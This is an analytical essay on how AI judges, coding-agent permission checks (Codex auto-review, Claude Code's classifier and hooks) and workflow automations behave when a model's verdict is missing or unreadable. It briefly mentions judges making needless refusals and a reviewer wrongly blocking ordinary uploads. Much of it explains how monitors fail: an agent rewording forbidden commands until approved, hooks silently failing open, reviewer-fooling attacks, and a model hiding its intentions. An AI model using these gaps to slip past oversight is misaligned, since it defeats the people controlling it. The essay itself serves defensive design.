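A judge that is reliable in one setting can be useless in another. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge machine-generated code comments in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. Each judge had to return JSON with an overall grade and a list of errors. They tried four kinds of prompt and translated everything, including the JSON field names, into the language of the comments.

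Most judges rarely produced unreadable output, but the small open model gpt-oss-20b did so on more than 20% of prompts. LongCat Flash Chat failed more often in every language when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Qwen3 VL 235B almost never failed in most settings, but failed often with the step-by-step prompt in Greek. The causes included malformed JSON, repetition that continued until the length cap, and unnecessary refusals.

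With the same step-by-step prompt, more than 60% of Qwen3 VL's replies in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch were valid JSON with nothing in the fields. A parser accepts these replies, and code that counts the listed errors would find none and could treat the comment as flawless. Requiring a grade and at least one character in each text field would catch most of them. An empty error list is harder to detect as a failure because it is also the correct output for a good comment. A required field such as `errors_found: yes/no` would help distinguish a failed reply from a good comment.

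Step-by-step prompts produced the closest agreement with human experts overall, so a team can't solve this just by avoiding them. It has to test each combination of model, language and prompt it plans to use. If the shop tested its guard only in English, it might miss empty verdicts on Dutch refund requests.

### How unreadable verdicts change a safety score

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 replies from each of two models. It rates 850 of model A's replies as safe and 50 as unsafe, and its verdicts on the other 100 are unreadable. For model B, it rates 900 as safe and 100 as unsafe, with no unreadable verdicts. The share of safe replies depends on how the researchers count the 100:

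| Unreadable verdicts count as | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Missing | 94.4% | 90.0% |
| Unsafe | 85.0% | 90.0% |

Model A is either five points better than model B or five points worse, depending on how the unreadable verdicts are counted. In general, if a share s of the verdicts are readable and safe and a share u are unreadable, the true score by this judge's standards lies between s and s + u. Leaving out the unreadable verdicts gives a score of s / (1 − u).

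Leaving out unreadable verdicts assumes that those replies are as likely to be safe as the rest, which may not be true. If the judge tends to refuse when a reply is especially harmful, 60 of the 100 replies with unreadable verdicts might be unsafe. Model A's score would then be 89.0%, slightly below model B's, rather than the 94.4% it gets when they are left out.

The effect reverses when researchers test a guard on harmful prompts. If the guard flags 850 of 1,000, passes 50 and returns 100 unreadable verdicts, counting those 100 as "unsafe" raises its detection rate from 85% to 95%. The most useful figure is the one that matches how the deployed code handles unreadable verdicts. That would be 85% under the Llama Guard wrapper's rule and 95% with a wrapper that fails closed, but in the second case researchers should also count unreadable verdicts on harmless prompts as false alarms.

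Broadwater's results show a similar effect, although there the tested models produced the gibberish and the judge's verdicts were readable. If gibberish doesn't count as a safety failure, GPT-OSS 20B fails 1.7% of the time and Gemma 3N E4B fails 19.5% of the time, about 11 times as often. Counting gibberish as a failure raises GPT-OSS's rate to 7.8%, and Gemma then fails 2.5 times as often.

Small failure rates are less of a problem. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) excludes unreadable scores, which make up less than 3% of the total for each of its seven judges. It also checks that the kinds of failure are about equally common with the original and altered inputs, and concludes that the exclusions don't systematically bias its comparisons. This check is worth copying, but missing 3% of verdicts could still hide or create a two-point difference.

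Gupta and colleagues' study shows why the number of verdicts matters. It found that judges became an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points more lenient on two safety benchmarks when told that their scores would have consequences for the model. The paper reports that its parser read all 18,240 judgments, but on one of those benchmarks, the detailed tables list only 129 to 140 of 150 judgments per row for one judge, DeepSeek-R1. Whatever the reason, the missing share, 7% to 14%, is larger than the average effect.

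The clearest real example is in Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They rewrote safety policies without changing the meaning and measured how often judges changed their verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when they simply asked again. Three of the four main judges always returned readable JSON. Gemini 3 Flash did not, even though the code retried up to twice. These are its results under two counting rules, based on 735 comparisons, of which 153 were unreadable:

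| Unreadable comparisons | Extra changes of verdict | Overall reliability score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 7.6% | 0.41 |
| Counted as changed verdicts | 26.6% | 0.03 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.28, so the counting rule determines whether Gemini or DeepSeek was the least reliable judge. The paper says in one place that Gemini is last under either rule, but its scores contradict this, and a later passage says the order can change.

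The upper figure of 26.6% understates the worst case. The researchers had already dropped 55 of Gemini's 300 test items because they couldn't establish a baseline verdict for them. Counting every comparison for those items as a changed verdict would raise the figure to about 40%.

Weng, Feng and Xie chose not to enforce a schema, partly because it wouldn't have worked equally well for every judge. Gemini's API accepted the setting for JSON output but returned prose without an error. Developers who rely on such a setting should therefore still check the replies.

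The paper proposes a "Judge Card", a standard summary to publish with a judge's results. It includes the exact model version, whether the provider enforced the output format, how the code parsed replies and retried failures, how many verdicts were unreadable, and the scores under both counting rules. A team could keep the same record for its guard model and update it whenever the model, prompt or parser changes.

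## How coding agents handle failed permission checks

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code run commands on a developer's computer, where a mistake can delete work or leak a password. Both products have a mode in which a second model, instead of the developer, approves or rejects risky commands. If that model gives no readable verdict, both products normally block the command. But when the check scripts that developers add to Claude Code break, they mostly let the command continue.

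### A risky command in Codex

Suppose the shop's developer asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused versions of the code on a laptop. The agent decides to delete a branch from the shared server as well, with `git push origin --delete old-checkout`. In Codex, the command goes through these steps:

1. The sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces, stops it. By default, Codex can write only inside the project folder and can't use the network, which this command needs.
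2. The agent asks for approval to run the command outside the sandbox.
3. By default, the request goes to the developer. In auto-review mode, it goes to a separate reviewer agent, which sees a shortened transcript and the exact command but not the main agent's hidden reasoning.
4. The reviewer assesses the risk and whether the user authorized the action. It can approve low and medium risks, and it must deny critical ones. A high risk needs clear enough authorization and no rule against it.
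5. If the reviewer approves, the command runs. If it denies, the agent receives the reason.

The reviewer should probably deny this request, because the developer never mentioned the server.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720.

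This makes failing closed less disruptive, because a reviewer outage would block only about 7% of actions. However, one blocked action can still stall a whole task.

### When the reviewer gives no verdict

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex fails closed if it can't build the reviewer's prompt, if the review session fails, or if it can't parse the reply. Codex reports a timeout separately, but still doesn't run the action.

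An early case came from an error in Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's API. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a blog about Codex, reports that the review finished without an assessment and Codex denied the request. OpenAI's developers fixed the cause in March 2026 but kept the rule of denying requests that have no assessment.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. The page doesn't explain why, but the purpose may be to keep the agent from treating a timeout as a denial. After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, and to continue only with a materially safer alternative or else stop and ask the user.

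Telling the agent to look for a safer alternative would be bad advice after a timeout. If the agent was trying to download an ordinary package and the reviewer's server was busy, there may be no safer alternative. The agent might abandon a sound plan or tell the developer that the package is dangerous. The reviewer also reads some of the agent's messages to the user, so a false claim of danger could influence its next decision. Codex can withhold the action and still report accurately that the action has not been reviewed.

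### Codex's circuit breaker

Codex has a circuit breaker that ends the current turn (the agent's work on one user message) after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Any other result resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent that mixes harmless requests with forbidden ones can avoid the first limit, but the second can still catch it.

Chance alone will almost never trip the breaker. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied about 1% of requests. If denials were independent, the probability of any three given reviews all ending in denial would be less than one in a million. When the breaker does trip, the likely cause is that either the agent is trying to do something the policy forbids or the reviewer is faulty.

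The reviewer had such a fault in July 2026, according to a later post by Vaughan (2026). New instructions led it to flag ordinary code uploads to private repositories as data theft, and routine package publishing as an attack on the software supply chain. OpenAI restored the old policy four days later. These verdicts were wrong but readable, so the rules for missing verdicts did not apply. The effect on developers was much like that of an outage in a system that fails closed.

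A developer who disagrees with a denial can type `/approve` and choose the blocked action from a list of recent ones. This allows one retry of that exact action, which goes back to the reviewer. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### The same command in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode can decide which actions to check without a sandbox. It applies fixed rules first, and most file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without a model's approval. A command to delete a branch on the server would go to a guard model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

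Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes almost the same case in its list of real incidents, in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a server. It describes a classifier with two stages:

1. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then writes a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is "no", the command runs.
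2. If the answer is "yes", the model reads the same material again, reasons about it, and gives a final verdict.

Anthropic measured the errors after each stage:

| Error | Test cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a harmless action | 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allows an action that goes beyond what the user wanted | 52 real actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allows data theft | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

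The second stage can only overturn a block, so it reduces false alarms and increases misses. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, it cuts wrong blocks from about 850 to 40. It also lets through roughly nine of the 52 dangerous actions, up from three or four. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. These figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default classifier is now Sonnet 5.

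In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's own prose, so the agent can't argue for its plan. It doesn't see tool results either, so a hostile web page can't pass instructions to it directly or pad its input until it times out, as in the attack that Zhou and colleagues tested on other guards. Codex's reviewer does see tool results, though Codex shortens the transcript first. Anthropic accepts that, without tool results, its classifier can't tell whether an agent asking to cancel "job abc123" looked that ID up or invented it.

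### When Claude Code gets no verdict

Anthropic's documentation confirms that an unavailable classifier and an unreadable reply both leave the command unrun. Claude Code's responses differ by cause, as Anthropic explains in its guide to error messages:

| Cause | The command | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is down, overloaded or too slow | Doesn't run | The agent usually tries again |
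| Claude Code can't parse the classifier's reply | Doesn't run | A retry usually works |
| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request | Doesn't run | The agent turns to other tasks, because a retry would fail too |
| The conversation is too long and Claude Code can't shorten it | Waits for the developer, or doesn't run if nobody is there | The developer approves or denies it |
| Anthropic's server reviews the action but returns no verdict | Doesn't run | The turn stops after ten such responses in a row |

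When a denial comes from the safety filter, Claude Code tells the agent that it isn't a judgment that the action is unsafe. Earlier versions sent the same message as for a genuine block and counted these denials toward the limit on repeated blocks. Anthropic now makes the same distinction that OpenAI makes for timeouts.

If a response arrives complete but without the server-side review's results, perhaps because a company's own gateway removed them, Claude Code sends the action to its own classifier. If the response ends early or the results are unreadable, it denies the action. It also denies an action if another program changed the command after the review, because the verdict applied to the original command.

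Malformed tool calls are handled less strictly than failed permission checks, because no action is waiting to run. When a reply indicates a tool call but contains none, Claude Code asks the model for the call up to two more times, then ends the turn if it still hasn't received one. If the connection fails after the model has finished writing a tool call, Claude Code keeps that call and continues from there, because resending the request could lead it to run the same command twice.

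### Denials and limits in Claude Code

After a denial, the agent receives the classifier's reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. If a denial ended the session instead, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would wrongly end about 55% of sessions with 200 checks of harmless actions.

But letting the agent continue also gives it more chances to get a dangerous action approved, much as a retry loop gives a model more chances to invent a value. If the classifier had a 17% chance of missing each attempt, an agent that kept rewording a forbidden command could get it approved within ten attempts up to 84% of the time, so the pipeline needs to limit attempts.

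Claude Code's auto mode pauses after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. If the developer approves the action, it runs and auto mode resumes. Codex is stricter because its reviewer can still refuse an action the developer has approved. That helps when the developer approves actions without reading them, but Claude Code's approach is better when the classifier blocks an action by mistake.

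Anthropic originally said that Claude Code terminated an unattended run at either limit, because nobody was there to ask. According to its current documentation, the agent now continues without the blocked action, and repeated blocks don't stop the run.

An unattended run ends when the permission check returns ten responses in a row without a verdict, but 20 denials don't end it. This makes some sense because an agent with a working check can still finish other parts of its task, while one with a broken check may be unable to do anything useful. However, an agent that repeatedly attempts forbidden actions deserves attention, and nobody will notice it during an unattended run. A team that leaves agents running overnight should count the denials itself and stop the run when there are too many.

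### Hooks that fail open

Developers can add their own checks to Claude Code with hooks, which are programs that run at set points, such as before each command. For example, a hook could block any command that mentions a live database. Because a hook can be ordinary code, it doesn't have to depend on a model's judgment.

A hook script reports its result mainly through its exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends. According to Anthropic, a code of 0 means that the hook doesn't block the action, unless it also prints a JSON object that denies the action. A code of 2 blocks the action. On most events, any other code without valid JSON counts as an error and doesn't block the action.

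Using exit code 1 to block a command is an easy mistake to make, because 1 is the usual code for failure. A Python script normally exits with 1 when it crashes. If a hook that protects a database needs a package that isn't installed, it crashes every time and never blocks anything. Claude Code displays an error notice but still runs the command.

Since version 2.1.295, developers have been able to set `onFailure` to `"block"`, which makes a broken hook fail closed. The setting covers most failures but not all of them, according to the detailed rules that Anthropic publishes:

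| What the hook does before a command | Default | With `onFailure: "block"` |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with code 2 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Crashes with code 1 and prints no JSON | Continues | Blocks |
| Can't start, because the file is missing | Continues | Blocks |
| Runs out of time | Continues | Blocks |
| Exits with 0 and prints an object with a syntax error inside | Continues | Blocks |
| Exits with 0 and prints a log message, then a JSON denial | Continues | Continues |
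| Exits with 0 and prints a JSON denial that is cut off | Continues | Continues |

"Continues" means that the command goes on to Claude Code's normal permission checks, where the classifier or the developer may still stop it. A broken hook does the most damage when it is the only check, for example, when a rule already allows the command or the developer has turned off the other checks.

The last two rows are silent failures. Claude Code treats the output as JSON only if it starts with an opening bracket and ends with a closing one. It treats anything else as plain text, which is valid hook output and so not an error. A developer who adds a debugging line such as `print("checking command")` can disable the hook's denials without triggering an error notice. Denying with exit code 2 is safer because it blocks the action regardless of what the hook prints.

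A few kinds of hook already fail closed. On Windows, some failed hooks block the command if Git Bash, a program for running Unix-style scripts, is missing. Hooks written as functions in Anthropic's development kit block a tool call if they time out. When a hook calls an outside tool, Claude Code refuses the command if it can't read the tool's answer, but lets the command continue if the tool reports an error or isn't connected. With this many exceptions, the best way to find out what a hook does when it fails is to break it on purpose. Anthropic suggests testing this by setting `onFailure`, leaving the script file missing, and asking the agent to run a harmless command.

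The fail-open default makes more sense for hooks that don't enforce a policy. Developers also use hooks to tidy code, write logs and show notifications, and few would want a broken notification to stop their work. A hook that enforces a policy uses the same mechanism, so it also fails open unless its author knows to change the default.

In 2026, a user of Cursor, another coding tool, reported a similar problem in which a hook returned malformed JSON and the command ran anyway. A single report is weak evidence of how current versions of Cursor behave.

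### Why the companies want fewer prompts

When a permission check breaks, a coding agent can take the cautious option of asking a person, though OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that frequent approval requests make developers less safe.

Trębacz and colleagues describe three ways developers undermine permission checks. Developers switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox and the approval requests. They write rules that are far too broad. For example, a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which can run almost any program. They also approve commands they don't understand.

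Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that users approved 97% of the prompts they did see.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of all requests. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests in its own tests. Measuring attention requires planting a dangerous command and seeing who notices it.

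### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Anthropic then ran auto mode on the same commands.

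People blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Person blocked | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Having people check every command that auto mode allowed would have added little. People caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%. Auto mode caught 800 of the 910 commands that people missed.

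Approval fatigue explains part of the result. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even 17% is very low, so reducing the number of prompts alone would not make people reliable reviewers. Many testers may not have read the prompts, or may not have understood the commands.

When a pipeline's guard fails, handing the decision to a person can therefore be close to failing open. The earlier refund example assumed a reviewer who misses one harmful refund in ten. If the reviewer instead missed 86%, as these testers did, the cost rule would never favor asking about the forty-dollar refund, because it would always be cheaper to either pay or block it.

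The same concern applies to two of Claude Code's fallbacks. Claude Code passes the decision to the developer when a conversation is too long for the classifier or when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row. In the second case, the classifier has just judged the action dangerous, so an inattentive approval is worse than usual. The developer will have seen few prompts until then, which should help, but the early-session figure suggests it won't help much.

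Real developers may well be more attentive than the testers, who were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. Each tester saw only one planted command among many ordinary prompts, and nothing marked it as unusual. By contrast, a shop employee who receives one held refund also sees a note that the safety check failed. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This suggests that people engage when they get a meaningful question, although they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

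The study doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands either, so it compares only one of the two kinds of error.

### The companies' interest in the results

Both companies sell these agents and benefit when the agents work longer without interruption. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The company designed and published the study of human reviewers to support making auto mode the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason, but an independent study with developers working on their own projects would be more convincing.

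Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supporting evidence is weaker because developers chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The flagged sessions also may not be typical, and a model graded them.

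Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 kinds of attack hidden in outside content, trying each kind ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's auto-review. This comparison is little help in judging the two permission checks, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without one. With their checks turned off, the average success rate was 0.09% for Claude and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic acknowledges that OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review, which could change the results.

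OpenAI's reported 99.1% approval rate measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. On synthetic tests, OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of actions where planted instructions called for running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The denial rate for planted instructions falls to 90.2% when all types are included, such as instructions to delete or alter data, though OpenAI considers most of the extra misses too minor to block.

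Trębacz and colleagues also found attacks that misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that the reviewer can't guarantee security. They add that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor. A rule for missing verdicts would not help in either case, because the reviewer would return a readable approval in the first and receive no request in the second.

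## Evidence from workflow automation and security operations

Codex and Claude Code come with rules for what happens when a permission check returns no verdict, but people who build their own automations have to write such rules themselves. Public examples of these automations contain few rules tied to a model's output, and developers have reported what happened when the rules were missing or wrong.

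### Error handling in public workflows

n8n is a platform where users build automations by connecting steps, called nodes, on a screen. One node might receive an email, the next might ask a model to classify it, and a third might send a reply. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analyzed 6,003 public n8n templates that use a language model. They found platform-level error handling, such as a retry setting, in 1,829. In only 684, about 11% of the total, could they trace it to a model's output.

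They started at each node with error handling and followed the connections backwards. If they reached a model before a tool or another error handler, they counted the error handling as related to the model. This cautious method probably misses some cases. It also leaves out ordinary checks, such as a node that pays a refund only if the verdict is "allow".

The other 89% may still fail closed. By default, an error in an n8n node stops the workflow, so a template with no error handling usually blocks the later steps. Wrong or empty outputs that cause no error are more dangerous.

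Tang and colleagues found 5,383 places with error handling. Some have more than one kind, so these counts add up to more than that:

| Kind of error handling | Count | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| "On Error" options | 2,608 | Stops, continues or passes on the error |
| Retry On Fail | 1,854 | Runs the node again after an error |
| Always Output Data | 1,575 | Returns an empty item if the node has no data |
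| Stop And Error | 111 | Makes the workflow fail on purpose |
| Error Trigger | 100 | Starts a separate workflow after a failure |
| Sub-workflow error output | 31 | Handles an error in a workflow run by another |

It would be a mistake to count all 2,608 "On Error" settings as failing open. n8n's *Work with nodes* describes three options, and the study puts them in one category. Suppose the shop's guard is a node and it breaks:

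- Under "Stop Workflow", the refund doesn't run.
- Under "Continue", the next node runs with the last valid data, which could be the refund request itself. If that node pays refunds, the workflow has failed open. If it first checks that the verdict equals "allow", it finds no verdict and the refund waits.
- Under "Continue (using error output)", the next node receives information about the error. The author could connect this to a message to staff or, carelessly, to the payment.

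The Always Output Data setting is also ambiguous. It lets a workflow continue when a search for a customer's earlier refunds correctly finds none, but after a model node it could turn a missing answer into an empty one that later nodes treat as real.

The low count for Error Trigger may also be misleading. n8n's *Handle errors gracefully* explains that an error workflow is separate from the workflow it monitors and that many workflows can share one, so a company could cover fifty automations with a single Error Trigger.

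### How model output reaches an action

Tang and colleagues also traced whether a model's output could reach a node that acts on an outside service, such as an email account or a database:

| Path from the model to an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through logic, such as a condition or a parser | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| With no control detected in between | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| No such path found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
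| Through a person's approval | 167 | 2.8% |
| No model found on a traceable path | 372 | 6.2% |

The study labels each template by the strictest control on any of its paths. A template that requires human approval to send a refund but not to update a customer's address therefore counts as having a human gate, so the share of templates with at least one uncontrolled path could be higher than 26.5%. The "logic" label can also overstate a template's controls, because a node that chooses between Slack and email counts as a control even though it checks nothing. On the other hand, the study looked for explicit signs of human approval and may have missed informal ones.

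Many of the uncontrolled actions are probably harmless. Text generation is the most common task, at 31% of templates, and the "outside action" may be a message in the author's own Slack channel. In one template in the paper, a model writes replies to incoming email and the workflow saves them as drafts, so a person still has to send them.

These figures describe templates, not production traffic. Many templates are tutorials or demonstrations, which leave out error handling to stay readable, and a company may add its own after importing one. Each template counts once, whether thousands of companies use it or nobody has run it. The files also don't show how often a model's output is malformed or whether a fallback works. The study is good evidence of what people copy when they start, but it doesn't measure the share of real actions that run unchecked.

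### A security agent that went quiet

*The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet*, a blog post by the developer of a security operations system, shows how an empty output can affect a live pipeline. A security operations center (SOC) is a team that investigates alerts about possible attacks. In this system, a language model does the analysts' work. For every alert, it posts a card in a chat room with its verdict (benign, suspicious or malicious), its reasoning and a recommended action. A person has to approve any destructive action.

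According to *The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet*, the failure went like this:

1. The computer running the main model went down.
2. A program called a failover wrapper, which the developer had written for this situation, switched to a backup model on another machine.
3. The backup replied to each request with a normal success code, but the verdict inside was empty.
4. The line `if verdict.disposition:` decided whether to post a card. The empty value counted as false, so the code skipped the card.
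5. The pipeline finished each alert without an error and moved on to the next.

The room had been silent for most of an hour when a colleague asked whether the bot was having a slow day. The dashboards showed nothing wrong. The developer spent about twenty minutes checking the chat service before looking at the machine running the main model. The cards started appearing again once that machine was back up.

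The human approval step didn't help, because people could only review cards that existed. When an alert has no verdict, the safe response is to show the alert to someone, but this code didn't show it to anyone.

The developer made three changes. A verdict without a disposition or reasoning now raises an error, which triggers an alert and lets the pipeline retry or call a person. The failover wrapper can now try the other model after an empty reply, whereas before it did so only after connection errors. A scheduled synthetic alert now runs through the whole system, and the developer gets a page if no card appears within a few minutes.

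This is one person's report about their own system, and it doesn't say how many alerts went missing or whether any were real attacks. The printed code requires all four fields of a verdict, so Pydantic would normally reject an empty object, and the post doesn't explain how one got through. Declaring fields as required doesn't replace testing how the running system handles an empty reply.

### Code reviews with no text

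dotCMS, a maker of content management software, had a more visible version of the same problem. Its developers use GPT-5.5 to review pull requests automatically. In June 2026, sfreudenthaler (2026), in *fix(codex-executor): handle response.incomplete + raise output-token budget*, reported that about 43% of recent reviews had produced no text. Developers saw a message that the job had failed before producing output.

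The cause was the 2,048-token length cap, which covered the model's hidden reasoning as well as its answer. The model sometimes used all the tokens on reasoning. OpenAI's service then marked the response "incomplete", but the review program recognized only "completed", "failed" and "error". The size of the code change didn't predict the failure, since a 137-line change failed while a 208-line change passed.

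The fix raised the cap to 8,000 tokens and taught the program to recognize incomplete responses. If a review is still empty because it ran out of tokens, the program retries once with at least 16,000 tokens and less reasoning. These changes make the retry sensible, since repeating the request with the old cap could easily have used up the tokens again.

If the retry also failed, the first version of the fix posted an explanation and ended the job normally. That turned out to be too quiet. Within an hour, the same developer merged a second change, *feat(codex-executor): clear human-facing outcome signaling*, because empty and partial reviews had the same friendly heading as real ones, and canceled reviews still appeared to be in progress. The program now records one of four outcomes:

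| Outcome | What developers see |
|---|---|
| Review complete | The normal heading |
| Review cut short | A warning heading above the partial text |
| No review | A "no output" heading and a red cross in the list of checks |
| Error | A failure message |

Canceled runs get their own heading. The review is only advisory, so developers can still merge code marked with a red cross. This is a reasonable way to fail open, because blocking merges would have held up about 43% of recent changes, and developers might have taken a green tick to mean that a model had read the code when it hadn't.

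The 43% comes without a total, so it is hard to know how precise it is. The team showed on a test pull request that the old version failed and the new one worked, but they didn't report the failure rate afterwards in either change.

### When blocking does the harm

Strict validation can also discard correct output. In *Our AI Got It Wrong in Production*, Jiménez describes an analytics assistant from the company Sealmetrics that answers questions in text and sometimes adds a chart. For a question that called for a comparison, the model put two data series in a chart field that accepted only one. The validator rejected the chart, and the server returned an error in place of the whole response, even though the text answer was correct.

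Sealmetrics found this failure once in 162 test questions sent to its live service, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 3.4%. The company now drops any chart it can't validate, logs a warning and keeps the text. This is better because the chart was optional and nothing depended on it.

Its other fix is more doubtful. When the model lists two series, the code now keeps only the first. The user then gets a comparison with one side missing and might take the chart as the full answer. Dropping the chart or telling the user it is incomplete would be safer.

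The largest case is the November 2025 Cloudflare outage discussed earlier, which involved an ordinary machine-learning classifier, not a language model. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the classifier's configuration file normally held about 60 features, and the software allowed up to 200. A change to a database filled the file with duplicates and pushed it over the limit. Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time, and they failed in different ways:

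- The newer version crashed and returned error pages.
- The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who had set rules to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. Customers who didn't use the score in their rules noticed nothing.

The zero was a default for a missing verdict, and customers' rules could not distinguish it from a real score. A separate "not scored" value would have let each customer choose how to handle missing verdicts.

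In the same outage, Cloudflare's login service for company applications also failed closed, and nobody reached an application without logging in. Failing closed is inconvenient but probably right for a login check. Cloudflare took about two hours to become confident of the cause. The system alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the team at first suspected an attack.

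Banks and hospitals appear not to have published equally detailed reports about malformed model outputs, but the n8n study includes a finance template that reads invoices and updates payment records. The template removes code fences, checks for duplicates and sends ambiguous cases to a person, but Tang and colleagues point out that it doesn't fully check the extracted values against the original invoice.

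### Recording that there was no verdict

Both the security agent and Cloudflare's older software didn't distinguish between a check that found nothing and a check that didn't work. The simplest remedy is a separate state, `no_verdict`, that the code sets when it has no usable answer. It differs from an escape value such as `cannot_tell`, which the guard returns after examining the evidence. A person needs to study the delivery records for a refund marked `cannot_tell`, while one marked `no_verdict` may only need a working guard.

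Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that used this distinction. The prototype turned industrial shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew. When one prompt produced the whole summary, every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. A crew reading an empty section couldn't tell whether the shift had been quiet or the model had left something out.

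The team rebuilt the system so that ordinary code copied facts such as times and severity levels from the log, and the model made only the judgments. This raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47%. All remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions. The team then had the code explicitly record what it had examined and that it had found nothing, and the share rose to 100%.

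The 100% is less impressive than it sounds because the final evaluation measured whether sections were present, and the logs were synthetic. More importantly, when the model returned an empty list of follow-up tasks, the code recorded that nothing had been identified, and it would do the same if the list were empty because the model had failed. Code can safely write "nothing to report" if it has counted the source records itself and found none. If the model returns an empty list, the code needs some sign that the model processed the records, such as a required statement of which ones it read.

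Human reviewers can also fail to return a verdict. One n8n template in the study sends a draft to a reviewer and has three outcomes: approved, rejected and timed out. Timeouts go to a manager. Without the timeout path, an unanswered request might wait forever or, worse, count as approval.

### Noticing a missing answer

Error monitors would have caught dotCMS's problem but not the security agent's. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows a Microsoft monitor that raises an incident if more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. dotCMS's failure rate of 43% was far above that threshold, but the security agent's was zero because every call to the backup succeeded.

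This seems to be a general weakness. Chen and colleagues studied incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Users were often the ones to report invalid outputs. Monitors in the AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%). Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap, and monitoring has probably improved since.

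A team can catch many silent failures by comparing the number of inputs with the number of outputs. The security agent was supposed to post a card for every alert, including benign ones, so the two counts should have matched. If 40 alerts went in and no cards came out, something was broken, even if the error log showed no errors. The shop could similarly check every hour that the totals for `allow`, `deny`, `cannot_tell` and `no_verdict` added up to the number of refund requests.

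It should also set an alert on the share of `no_verdict` results. If the guard handles 2,000 requests a day and normally gives no verdict on ten of them (0.5%), fifty in a day would almost certainly mean that something had changed. But the alert would miss a careful attacker who barely changed the total, like the one in the earlier payments example. The shop would have a better chance of seeing a pattern if it broke the figures down by customer, amount and source of the text.

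A synthetic request, like the security developer's scheduled alert, covers quiet periods when there is too little traffic to count. But it tests only one easy case, so it could keep passing while the guard failed on every message in Dutch.

### Testing backups and breaking things on purpose

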